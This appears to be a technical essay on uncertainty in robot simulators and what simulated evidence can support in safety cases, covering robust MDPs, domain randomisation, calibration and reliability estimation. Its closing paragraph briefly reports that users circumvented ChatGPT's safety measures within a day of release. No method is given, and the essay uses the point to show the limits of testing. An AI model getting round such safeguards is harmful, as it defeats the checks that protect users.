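$$V(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

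Here $r(s,a,s')$ is the reward for the step. The ordinary equation uses a single known distribution instead of taking the minimum. To solve the robust version, a computer starts with any guess for $V$ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state. Each pass multiplies the largest error in the guess by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal across a wet floor or by a longer dry route. Reaching the goal is worth 100 by the wet route and 95 by the dry one, and a fall is worth nothing. In the simulator the robot falls on 2% of wet crossings and never on the dry route, so the wet route is better, with an expected value of 98 against 95. If the uncertainty sets allow a fall probability of up to 10% on the wet route and 1% on the dry one, the worst-case values are 90 and about 94, and the robust policy takes the dry route.

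This protection adds little computing time. In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) report practically no extra computing time for well-chosen sets of transition matrices. Iyengar's robust calculations with 500 states took up to about twice as long as ordinary ones.

A robust policy can perform somewhat worse than an ordinary one if the original model was right. Iyengar generated random problems in which a decision maker chooses when to stop a process, and estimated the transition probabilities from simulated data. With uncertainty sets at the 95% confidence level, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one in the estimated model, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. The two policies differed in only a few states. However, these problems had no structural error, because the data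 came from exactly the kind of process the model assumed.

### Why separate sets are solvable and pessimistic

With separate sets, the adversary's choice in one state never restricts its choice in another, so the computer can find the worst case one state at a time. Without this independence, even calculating the worst-case value of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Grand-Clément shows this with an environment that gives a reward in only one state. The adversary does best if it can send the system on a tour of every other state before it returns there, and deciding whether such a tour exists is a well-known NP-hard problem.

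Grand-Clément also proves that, apart from a technical condition about averages of models, the robust Bellman equation is correct for all rewards, starting states and discount factors only if the sets for different states are independent.

The drawback is that separate sets let the adversary combine assumptions that contradict each other. Suppose a floor's friction is unknown but the same everywhere. The adversary can still make the floor slippery wherever the robot turns and sticky wherever it needs to slide. No floor with uniform friction is like that, so the worst case is worse than anything the robot could meet.

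Iyengar gives the example of an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, each of them blue or green. Someone draws a ball and learns first whether it is green and then, if it isn't, whether it is red or blue. Suppose that between 9 and 45 of the balls are blue. The probability of drawing red is one third whatever the number. But an adversary with a separate set for each step can assume 9 blue balls at the first, so that the ball is not green with probability 39/90, and 45 at the second, so that a ball that isn't green is red with probability 30/75. The probability of red is then about 17%.

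Separate sets also let the adversary change the model each time the system returns to a state. Iyengar suggests this may be reasonable for a road network, where traffic can change before a driver returns to the same junction, but not for a data network, where signals return much sooner.

If the environment is unknown but fixed, a policy can learn about it. In an example of Grand-Clément's, an agent chooses between two actions at every second step. One action always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but nobody knows which is which. With $\gamma=0.99$, a policy without memory can guarantee only about 25, by choosing at random each time. A policy that remembers the result of its first choice guarantees about 49. This memory would not help if the adversary could swap the two actions at every visit.

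Sets that link the states avoid some of this pessimism. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that these sets can be narrower, but its guarantee for the training algorithm weakens the further a set is from one that treats the states independently.

### Randomised simulators and adversaries

Robots have too many possible states for a computer to work through them all, so engineers usually build the uncertainty into training instead. Domain randomisation draws new simulator settings from chosen ranges during training. It maximises the average value over those settings, which is a weaker aim than maximising the worst case. A policy that scores 100 in 99% of the settings and 0 in the rest averages 99, so it ranks above a policy that scores 95 in all of them. A compromise is to maximise the average over the worst 5% of settings, where the first policy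 scores only 80 and the second still scores 95.

*GzDRL* (2026) trained two policies to balance a pendulum on a simulated quadrotor drone, one with fixed settings and the other with mass, inertia and motor response times that varied by 10% either way. Over 1,000 randomised episodes, the first policy averaged a score of 440 and the second 643. The test used the same kind of variation as the second policy's training, so it shows that this policy can handle the errors its designers thought of.

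The method also has a counterpart for AI agents that use software tools. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trains such agents by replacing sensor noise with noisy text, motor errors with temporary failures of online services, and physical clutter with irrelevant tools.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) came closer to the worst case in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* by training an adversary. They argued that engineers could not list every setting that might differ in reality, but could treat model error as extra forces on the robot. Higher friction, for instance, acts like an extra force against the direction of motion.

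Pinto and colleagues train two neural networks alternately. The first, called the policy, controls the robot, and the second pushes on chosen parts of it, such as its feet. The second network receives the negative of the policy's reward, so it learns to push where and when a push does the most harm. The policy then trains against these pushes. They trained 50 policies for each task. In four simulated walking, hopping and swimming tasks, policies trained this way scored better on average than ordinary ones, even when nothing pushed them. The tests did not include a real robot.

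An adversary's pushes can depend on the robot's state, so they can imitate a change in how the robot responds to commands, which random disturbances do poorly. They can even represent some structural errors. For example, a push on the simulated drawer could stand in for the missing catch, but only if someone had thought to let the adversary push the drawer as well as the robot.

The maximum force corresponds to the size of the uncertainty set. If it is zero, the method is ordinary training. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task.

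### What successful transfers show

Controllers trained in simulation now work on many kinds of real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues list four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain, two-legged walkers, robot hands, arms that assemble parts, and drones that outperform human champions. Many recent projects move the policy from simulator to robot without further training. *SimVLA* (2026) does this for a mobile robot that handles objects in kitchens, after training with random changes to camera position, cabinet height, lighting and object mass. *M3imic* (2026), which describes a controller that makes a robot copy whole-body movements, varies the friction coefficient from 0.1 to 1.6 and adds random pushes.

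These results show that many tasks do not need exact simulation. They are weaker evidence that the assumed ranges contain the real environment, since a policy can succeed outside the ranges it trained on. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) reports that all known bounds on the sim-to-real gap under domain randomisation require at least a finite set of actions. Most robot commands vary continuously, so these bounds offer limited help.

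In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann and colleagues trained a drone's controller in simulation, then recorded real flights and compared them with the simulator's predictions. They fitted models of the differences in the drone's motion and observations, added these to the simulator, and continued training there, so they did not rely on assumed ranges alone. The drone beat human champions, which is evidence for measuring the error under the conditions of use.

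Simulated scores may not show whether randomisation helped. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that policies trained with and without randomisation had roughly similar scores in simulation. It also reports that randomising the robot's motor gains had no clear benefit and did not improve its real success rate.

### Where the size of the set comes from

The guarantee holds only if the real environment is in the set, so someone has to justify the set's size. Iyengar's answer is to use data. Suppose that records show what happened on $n$ occasions when the system took action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\hat p$ be the observed frequencies of the next states. The set then contains every distribution $p$ that satisfies

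$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)\le\frac{F^{-1}(\omega)}{2n}$$

where $\omega$ is the confidence level and $F$ is the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of possible next states. For large $n$, the set contains the real distribution with a probability of about $\omega$.

With ten possible next states and 95% confidence, this limits the total variation error to about 21% after 100 observations and 6.5% after 1,000. Lowering the limit to 0.25% would take about 680,000 observations of that one state and action. The 95% confidence applies to each set separately. If 100 independent sets each have a 95% chance of containing the truth, the chance that all of them do is only 0.6%, so a guarantee for the whole policy needs larger sets or more data.

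A robot that almost never returns to exactly the same state cannot collect such records, so its engineers choose ranges for the simulator's settings. *GOTT* (2026), on robot hands that manipulate objects, varied motor stiffness from half to twice the value measured on the real hardware, and object mass from half to three times the nominal value. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026) recommends varying a small drone's mass by 20% either way, and describes its ranges as having worked well in practice. These ranges are sensible for training, but they are not confidence regions, because the probability that they contain the true values is unknown.

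Structural error, such as the missing catch on the drawer, can lie outside any such range. Automatic domain randomisation widens the ranges as the policy improves, but *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey of models, learning and systems, points out that it adapts only the parameters that someone has selected. Widening a range can still help when an extreme value of one setting happens to imitate an effect that the simulator omits.

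Making the set very large does not solve the problem, because the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful. Suppose that rewards are at most 1 per step, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the robot can fall and never get up. If the set allows any per-step error of up to 10%, no policy can guarantee more than about 9 out of a possible 100. If the robot loses reward for falling, it may do best to stand still. *Physical AI*, a different 2026 survey with the same main title, reports that overly broad ranges produce cautious policies without fixing the failures that occur in use.

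Engineers could instead try several widths and keep the one whose policy works best on the real robot. This is often good engineering, but the evidence then comes from the real trials and not from the assumed set. Nilim and El Ghaoui give a more favourable example, where a robust route-planning strategy had a much better worst-case travel time than the ordinary one even when they had only roughly guessed the level of uncertainty. A rough guess can therefore be good enough for choosing a policy, but it doesn't support a numerical claim about that policy's real performance.

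### Reporting an error tolerance

A team can avoid choosing a size by asking how large the error could be before a given claim becomes false. For the claim that a policy's real value is at least $c$, the *error tolerance* is

$$\delta^*(\pi,c)=\max\Big\{\delta:\ \min_{T\,\text{within}\,\delta\,\text{of}\,T_{\text{sim}}}J_T(\pi)\ge c\Big\}$$

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim built info-gap theory, a general theory of decisions, on this idea. The decision-maker starts from a best estimate, surrounds it with sets of increasing size, and prefers the option that meets a stated requirement throughout the largest set. Stability margins are the same kind of tolerance, with the requirement that the control loop remain stable. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) gives conditions under which certain neural controllers remain stable despite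 a mismatch between the model and the real system.

Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 at every simulated step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so its simulated value is 100. The claim is that its real value is at least 80. In the worst case, each real step has a probability $\delta$ of ending all further reward, as with the robot that falls and can't get up. The policy's real value is then

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}=\frac{1}{0.01+0.99\,\delta}$$

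This is at least 80 if $0.01+0.99\,\delta\le0.0125$, which means $\delta$ can be at most about 0.25%. The tight value bound implies that no other error of the same size can lower the value more, so the claim holds for every environment within that distance of the simulator.

The same calculation gives the tolerance for other claims and horizons:

| Claim: real value as a share of simulated value | Tolerance at $\gamma=0.99$ | Tolerance at $\gamma=0.999$ |
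|---|---|---|
| at least 95% | 0.053% | 0.0053% |
| at least 90% | 0.11% | 0.011% |
| at least 80% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| at least 50% | 1.0% | 0.10% |

Making the horizon ten times as long cuts the tolerable error to about a tenth. A team can work out how much more accurate its simulator would have to be to support a stronger claim or one about longer operation.

The tolerance is much larger if errors do less damage. Suppose an error only knocks the robot over, and the robot gets up again with probability 0.1 per step. The real value is then at least 80 for any $\delta$ up to about 2.8%, which is eleven times the original tolerance. To use this figure, the team has to show that the real robot gets up that reliably after any error it might meet, including errors the simulator omits.

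Tolerances can also change which policy a team prefers. Policy A is the original one, for which any error is permanent. Policy B moves more slowly and earns 0.9 per step, but after a fall it has a 0.1 probability of getting up at each step. The simulated value is 100 for A and 90 for B. For the claim that the real value is at least 80, A tolerates an error of 0.25% and B tolerates 1.4%, so B is the safer choice despite its lower score. If the claimed minimum is above about 89, A has the larger tolerance.

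### Judging a tolerance of 0.25%

The calculation shows that the claim requires an error below 0.25%, but not that the real error is that small. Even a tolerance that looks large may be too small if the simulator is very wrong. Critics of info-gap theory, notably the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, have objected that it searches outward from an estimate that may be far from the truth, so it can miss what happens near the truth. This objection is strongest when someone presents a large tolerance as proof of safety, and weaker when they present it as a condition that still needs evidence.

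That condition is easier for an engineer to judge as a time between errors. If the robot takes ten steps per second, an error rate of 0.25% per step means one fatal error every 40 seconds on average. People who have watched similar robots run for hours may reasonably believe that theirs does better. They can also test this by running the robot for two minutes. If it takes 1,200 real steps without a fall, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.25% on the error rate, provided that falls are about equally likely at every step. A test on a dry floor would not establish that limit for a wet one.

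The claim about the robot with 10,000 clean runs has a much smaller tolerance, about 1 in 100,000 per step. Supporting that directly would take about 300,000 real steps without a failure, or 300 runs of 1,000 steps. When every error is fatal, the tolerance is little more than the claim restated as a rate per step, so it doesn't reduce the testing needed.

For continuous motion, a tolerance in physical units is usually easier to judge than one in total variation. Engineers can increase the robot's simulated mass or motor delay until the claim fails, then compare that value with what they know about the hardware. If the claim still holds with an extra 30 milliseconds of delay, and the slowest motor they have measured adds 12, they have good reason to think that delay alone won't make it fail. They would have to vary mass and delay together to find out whether a combination is worse. This method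 gives no tolerance for an effect that nobody has thought to include, so someone still has to judge how likely such an effect is to matter.

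## Giving unmeasured error a probability

An error tolerance shows how wrong a simulator can be before a claim fails, but not how likely the simulator is to be that wrong. The remaining option is to give the unmeasured error a probability. When a simulator predicts a measurable quantity, statisticians add an unknown error term to its output. For failures too rare to measure, risk analysts estimate the chance that the simulation is unsound as a whole.

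### Adding a discrepancy term

Kennedy and O’Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed the standard method for adding such a term. O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, writes the model as

$$z_i=\eta(x_i,\theta)+d(x_i)+v_i$$

Here $z_i$ is a measurement of the real system under conditions $x_i$, $\eta$ is the simulator's output with parameters $\theta$, and $v_i$ is measurement noise. The discrepancy $d(x)$ is the simulator's structural error under conditions $x$.

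Because $d$ is an unknown curve, its prior has to be a probability distribution over curves. Kennedy and O'Hagan used a *Gaussian process*, which makes the values of $d$ at nearby conditions similar. Before any measurements, the prior might give $d$ an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 everywhere. Each measurement then narrows the range of likely values at nearby conditions.

Brynjarsdóttir and O’Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, tested this on an imaginary "simple machine" that turns effort $x$ into work. The simulator assumes that the work is $\beta x$, where $\beta$ is the machine's efficiency. Friction makes the real output

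$$\frac{0.65\,x}{1+0.05\,x}$$

The true value of $\beta$ is 0.65, the efficiency at very small efforts. At an effort of 4, a machine without friction would produce 2.6 units of work, but the real one produces 2.17.

Without a discrepancy term, estimating $\beta$ means fitting a straight line through the origin. O'Hagan reports these estimates, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Range of efforts measured | 11 measurements | 91 measurements | Unlimited measurements |
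|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 |

With 91 measurements between 2 and 6, the estimate is 17 standard deviations below the true value. More data make the wrong answer look more certain, as Berk's theorem on misspecified models predicts. The fitted line also predicts poorly outside the range of the data. With $\beta=0.565$, it predicts 11.3 units of work at an effort of 20, where the machine produces 6.5.

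Adding a discrepancy term with a vague prior makes the estimate of $\beta$ much less certain, and more data no longer narrow it around the wrong value. But the estimate still misses the true value of 0.65, because many combinations of $\beta$ and the discrepancy fit the data equally well. The output of 2.17 at an effort of 4 could come from $\beta=0.65$ and a discrepancy of −0.43, or from $\beta=0.55$ and a discrepancy of −0.03. The measurements determine only the sum of the model's output and the discrepancy, so the split between them depends on the prior. A prior centred on zero makes small discrepancies more probable, which moves the estimate of $\beta$ towards the slope of the line that best fits the data.

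Knowledge of the physics can resolve this problem. Friction causes no loss at zero effort and a greater loss as effort increases. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan therefore required $d$ and its slope to be zero at $x=0$, and the slope to be negative at $x=0.5$ and $x=1.5$. With this more realistic prior, they recovered the true efficiency.

Within the range of the data, predicting the machine's output is easier than finding its efficiency. Even the vague prior gives good predictions at an effort of 1.5, and they improve with more measurements. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017) proves that the method's predictions can be consistent even though its parameter estimates can be unreasonable. At an effort of 6, more measurements do not help, because all the data lie below 4. Far from the data, the vague prior's average discrepancy returns to zero, so the prediction is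 the same as the fitted simulator's.

O'Hagan's second example shows how inaccurate extrapolation can be without a discrepancy term. An object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools. When O'Hagan fitted a simple simulator to 91 early readings, between times 0.1 and 1, it predicted a peak temperature of 19.4 at time 5.0. The real peak was 12.2 at time 2.24. The stated standard deviations, 1.55 for the temperature and 0.47 for the time, were far too small to account for these errors.

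A robot's policy often needs this kind of extrapolation, because training can take it to speeds and positions that nobody has measured. We could learn little about flinging satin from a discrepancy term fitted to slow stretches of it. *Thread Variant*, a guide from the mogp-emulator software project, suggests drawing a better prior from experts' beliefs about the simulator's faults, rough estimates from small simulator experiments, and formal statistical methods. Experts can describe the effect of friction this way, but not the effect of a catch they don't know exists.

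### Why several simulators can agree on a wrong answer

Another common approach is to run several different simulators, called an ensemble, and use the spread of their results to measure uncertainty. The spread reflects only how much the results differ, so it doesn't include any error the simulators share.

Suppose ten simulators predict a robot's stopping distance. Each has an error with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the correlation between any two errors is 0.8. The shared part of the error then has a standard deviation of about 4.5 cm, and the part specific to each simulator about 2.2 cm. The ten predictions differ by about 2.2 cm, so an engineer who treats them as independent gives their average a standard error of $2.2/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.7 cm. The true figure is

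$$\sqrt{4.47^2+\frac{2.24^2}{10}}\approx4.5\text{ cm}$$

which is more than six times as large. With 100 simulators, the engineer's figure would fall to 0.2 cm, while the true one would stay at about 4.5 cm.

In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) question whether the results of several imperfect models form a probability distribution for the real outcome. They cite a 2013 judgement by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its experts gave only about a two-thirds chance that the global temperature in 2100 would fall within the climate models' central 90% range, which raised the chance of an outcome outside that range from 10% to about a third.

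Teams that copy nothing from each other can still fail together because they find the same problems hard. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss critical programs that engineers build in several versions so that one can cover for another's faults. Experiments showed that this helps, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently, partly because an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two versions fails on a random tenth of these and on nothing else. Each version fails on 1 input in 1,000, so independence would imply that both fail on 1 in a million, but they actually both fail on 1 in 10,000. Simulators have a similar shared difficulty with contact between objects.

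### The chance that the simulation is unsound

A discrepancy term needs real measurements, and for very rare failures there may be none. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a cruder calculation. They were writing about physics experiments that some people feared could destroy the Earth, but the formula applies to any claim of a very small risk. Let $F$ be a failure in the next hour of use, and $S$ the proposition that the simulation is sound:

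$$P(F)=P(F\mid S)\,P(S)+P(F\mid\text{not }S)\,P(\text{not }S)$$

A simulation provides only the first of these four numbers. Suppose it gives a failure rate of 1 in 10 million per hour, there is a 1% chance that it is unsound, and the real rate in that case is 1 in 1,000. Then

$$P(F)=10^{-7}\times0.99+10^{-3}\times0.01\approx1.01\times10^{-5}$$

or about 1 in 100,000 per hour. That is a hundred times the simulated rate, and 99% of it comes from the second term.

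Ord and colleagues use "sound" to mean adequate for the claim rather than correct. They distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. In a robot simulator, the theory might treat all objects as rigid, the model might omit a drawer's catch, and the calculation might contain a collision bug like the one that threw Karl Sims's simulated creatures into the air.

One of their examples is the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954. Its designers understood the relevant theory and knew how much was at stake, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

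Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about a simulation raises a risk estimate that is already close to zero, because almost any other value is higher. This holds even though an unsound simulation could also be too pessimistic. For common failures, the correction barely matters. If a simulated robot drops 10% of objects, and a real one would drop 50% if the simulation were unsound, a 1% chance of unsoundness raises the estimate only to 10.4%.

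### What faster simulation improves

Developers of self-driving cars need a very large number of simulated drives because crashes are rare. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reduced that number by making the other cars in the simulation more dangerous. In one setting, a car travelled 400 m along a two-lane highway and crashed in about 1 in 6 million ordinary simulated drives. Estimating this rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, takes about 30 crashes, or 190 million drives.

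Their method uses *importance sampling*, which makes rare events more frequent and then gives each one less weight. If $P(x)$ is the probability of a drive $x$ in ordinary simulated traffic, and $q(x)$ its probability in the dangerous traffic, each crash counts as

$$W(x)=\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

of a crash. For instance, if a car cuts in sharply on 1 drive in 10,000 in ordinary traffic and 1 in 10 in the test, each crash that follows counts as one thousandth.

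The hard part is deciding which car should do what, and when. Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to choose when the most threatening nearby car should make a dangerous manoeuvre. They removed more than 99% of the steps from its training data because those moments were safe and gave the network nothing to learn from. With the resulting traffic, they needed about 91,000 drives instead of 190 million to estimate the crash rate. The weighted crash rates matched those from ordinary simulated traffic, overall and for each type of crash.

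Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the estimates from ordinary simulated traffic, whether or not that traffic resembles real traffic. They built the simulated traffic from recordings of real driving and say that results in it can represent a car's safety in the real world. But they say that a complete test would cover six layers of the driving environment, and that they mainly modelled two, the road's shape and the moving vehicles. The other layers include weather and temporary changes such as roadworks.

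They also drove a real car on two test tracks while it reacted to virtual traffic. This removes the error from simulating the car's motion, but the drivers around it are still simulated.

Such methods make it practical to test every new version of a driving system, but they improve only the estimate of $P(F\mid S)$ in the total-probability formula. If better sampling showed that the simulated failure rate was 1 in a billion per hour rather than 1 in 10 million, the total would fall by only 1%, whereas reducing the chance of an unsound simulation from 1% to 0.1% would cut the total by almost 90%. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) makes a related point about software: because fast computers now allow very extensive simulated testing, doubts about the test equipment and the program that decides whether a result is correct become more important than the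 number of tests.

### Thirty million hours

Real operation avoids the question of soundness, but it takes a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini treat failures as random events at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour. If every value of $\lambda$ is equally plausible at the start, then after $t$ hours without a failure

$$P(\lambda\le10^{-7})=1-e^{-10^{-7}t}$$

This reaches 95% at about 30 million hours, which matches the rule of three. Running day and night, one robot would need more than 3,400 years, and 1,000 robots would need almost three and a half years. Changing the software during that time would cast doubt on the evidence from the earlier hours.

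Under the same assumptions, a system that has run for $t$ hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running another $t$ hours without one. For example, a robot that has worked for 1,000 hours without failing is as likely as not to fail within the next 1,000.

A more optimistic prior shortens the test, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer watches a system for 1,000 hours and concludes that it has an even chance of lasting another million. Before the test began, the observer must already have given it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours.

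### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few engineers can justify a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Littlewood and other software reliability researchers developed, requires only a few beliefs. It uses the prior that gives the worst result among all those that fit these beliefs.

Suppose a team is 99% sure that the real failure rate is at most 1 in 10 million per hour, and is willing to say nothing else. The worst prior puts 99% of the probability exactly at that limit and the remaining 1% at a single higher rate. A very high rate would do the most damage, but a period without failures would make it implausible. A rate only just above the limit would remain plausible but do little damage. After $t$ hours without a failure, the worst choice is a rate of about $1/t$, and the expected failure rate is approximately

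$$10^{-7}+\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\frac{1}{2.718\,t}$$

The table compares this with the earlier calculation, which assumed a rate of 1 in 1,000 if the simulation is unsound. Both columns give expected failures per 10 million hours:

| Real hours without a failure | Rate if unsound fixed at 1 in 1,000 | Worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

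With no real hours, the worst prior assumes that an unsound simulation means certain failure in the first hour. After 10,000 hours without failure, assuming a fixed rate gives an expected failure rate nearly five times lower than the worst prior does. The estimate is that low only because a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would almost certainly have failed by then, while one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 might well have survived.

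The method is cautious only about what the team did not specify, and it uses the stated 99% as given. On their own, 100,000 hours without a failure support an upper limit of only 1 failure in 33,000 hours, by the rule of three. The much lower figure in the table comes mainly from the team's initial belief.

The worst prior also depends on the question. If the team wants to become more than 99% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million, the worst prior puts the remaining 1% just above that limit. A system with that rate is almost as likely to survive any given test, so the team's confidence never rises, however long the system runs without failing. The team needs another belief to become more confident, such as a probability that the system contains no dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini recommend collecting evidence for that probability, because a system without such faults would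 survive a test of any length.

### Where the 1% comes from

One objection to these calculations is that somebody has to make up the 1%. Littlewood and Strigini report that some respected engineers oppose assigning any probability to design faults, which they consider a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion. Self-delusion is a real danger, because a team that wants approval can choose a 0.01% chance of unsoundness instead of 1% and get a reassuring answer from the formula.

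But leaving the number out is also a judgement. Thompson and Smith point out that anyone who presents simulated frequencies as real probabilities has implicitly judged the model's structure to be perfect. In the formula, this means setting $P(\text{not }S)$ to zero, which is harder to defend than setting it to 1%.

The formula can also be useful without an exact value for the chance that the simulation is unsound. To claim a total risk below 1 in a million per hour, the team in the example must keep the second term below about $9\times10^{-7}$. If the failure rate would be 1 in 1,000 when the simulation is unsound, the chance of unsoundness has to be below 0.09%. A reviewer can ask what evidence supports such a low figure.

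Records of past mistakes give some idea of how often serious errors occur. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if they all checked as closely as the leading ones do. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious errors. They also cite studies of hospital drug charts that imply wrong doses in 1% to 2% of cases. Neither figure is about simulators, but both make a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error look optimistic for a long and complicated argument.

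Long arguments also have more places to go wrong. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, put the risk of a catastrophe below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was unsound. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but any observers would find that the Earth had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than 1 in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can therefore have a true conclusion, and $P(F\mid\text{not }S)$ may be small. Ord and colleagues consider this probability the hardest of the numbers to estimate.

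A record of past simulations would be more relevant than either medical figure. Suppose a team's previous $n$ simulators all proved adequate, and it starts with no opinion about its success rate. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini apply to methods of developing software, the expected chance that the next one is adequate is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After ten successes, the formula gives an 8% chance that the next simulator is inadequate. Reducing that to 1% takes 98 successes in a row. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure that resemblance for software.

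Published records may overstate the accuracy of simulators, because teams rarely write up one that misled them, or understate it, if researchers review forecasts that are already under suspicion. All five groundwater forecasts in the review that Oreskes and colleagues cite were inaccurate, but those five may not be typical. Most successful transfers from simulator to robot also confirm only modest claims, such as a 90% success rate, so they provide little evidence about whether a simulator can support a claim of 1 failure in 10 million hours.

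### Ranges instead of single numbers

If the evidence cannot distinguish a 0.1% chance of unsoundness from a 10% chance, the team can keep the whole range. This approach is called *imprecise probability*. Suppose the team also thinks that the failure rate of a system with an unsound simulation lies somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 per hour. The most favourable values give

$$10^{-7}\times0.999+10^{-5}\times0.001\approx1.1\times10^{-7}$$

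and the least favourable give

$$10^{-7}\times0.9+10^{-2}\times0.1\approx10^{-3}$$

The risk is therefore between about 1 in 9 million and 1 in 1,000 per hour. If the acceptable limit is 1 in 100, the team can go ahead without settling the disagreement. But a limit of 1 in a million falls well inside the range, so the team would need more evidence. Under a cautious rule, the team goes ahead only if the highest risk in the range is acceptable, much as a robust policy has to do well throughout its uncertainty set.

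The range also shows which evidence would help. More simulated runs would barely change the upper end, since almost none of it comes from the simulated rate. But suppose the real robot runs under supervision for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, without a failure. A failure rate of 1 in 100 is then practically impossible. The most damaging rate still plausible is about 1 in 1,000, and the upper end falls to about 1 in 25,000.

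Someone still has to choose the ends of the ranges, so the objection about invented numbers still applies. People also tend to make such ranges too narrow. A team that makes them wide enough to be safe may learn only that the risk lies between negligible and intolerable, though that may accurately describe what the team knows.

### Forecasts that people can check

How much to trust these probabilities depends on whether anyone can check similar ones against outcomes. Thompson and Smith call the world inside a simulation "model-land". Everything there has an exact definition and a known probability, so people can easily mistake the results for facts about reality. An event the model cannot produce, which they call a Big Surprise, has no probability in model-land.

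They distinguish "weather-like" from "climate-like" tasks. A weather model makes a new forecast every six hours, so within a few years its users have thousands of forecasts to compare with what happened. A climate forecast for 2100 can't be tested this way within the model's working life. The same robot can involve both kinds of task. Warehouse operators can check a simulator's predictions about grasping hundreds of times a day, but they can't check a prediction of one serious injury in 10 million hours.

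For weather-like tasks, Thompson and Smith recommend testing the model repeatedly on cases that nobody used to build it. A discrepancy term works well there because new data keep correcting it. For climate-like tasks, they reject statistical estimates of the discrepancy as "castles in the air" unless someone will assert that the underlying assumptions hold well enough. They recommend expert judgement about how the model relates to reality, as in the IPCC's two-thirds figure, with an explicit probability of a Big Surprise.

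Their position conflicts with Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan's less than it seems. Both pairs hold that prediction beyond the data depends on knowledge from outside the simulator. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan could write that knowledge into a prior because they knew friction only takes work away. Nobody can write a similar prior for an effect they haven't thought of, so a single probability that something is missing may be as much as the evidence allows.

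Thompson and Smith add that a model can help detect some surprises as they happen. Their forecasting systems show a "purple light" when the model enters a region without data or produces abnormal results, to warn users not to interpret the forecast as usual. A robot could slow down or stop on a similar signal. The signal would not help when everything looks normal until the moment of failure, as when a drawer slides freely until it reaches the catch.

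## What simulated evidence can support in a safety case

Doubt about a simulator weakens a simulated pass much more than a simulated failure. Engineers can repeat a simulated failure with real props, as Choromanski and colleagues did with their robot arms. A pass gives them nothing as specific to check, so to confirm it they have to run the real tests that the simulation was supposed to replace.

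### Finding failures and ruling them out

Suppose a new policy has a 30% chance of containing a certain dangerous fault. The simulator reveals the fault in 80% of the policies that have it and gives a false alarm for 20% of those that don't. After a simulated failure, the probability of the fault rises to 63%, and real trials of the situation in which the policy failed can then settle the question. After a simulated pass, the probability falls to about 10%. This is a useful reduction, but if the simulator misses the remaining faults because it leaves out their cause, more runs will not lower the probability further.

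Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the same distinction for large AI models. Testers can find unsafe behaviour for developers to fix, but testers who find nothing may have missed something serious. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safety measures within a day.

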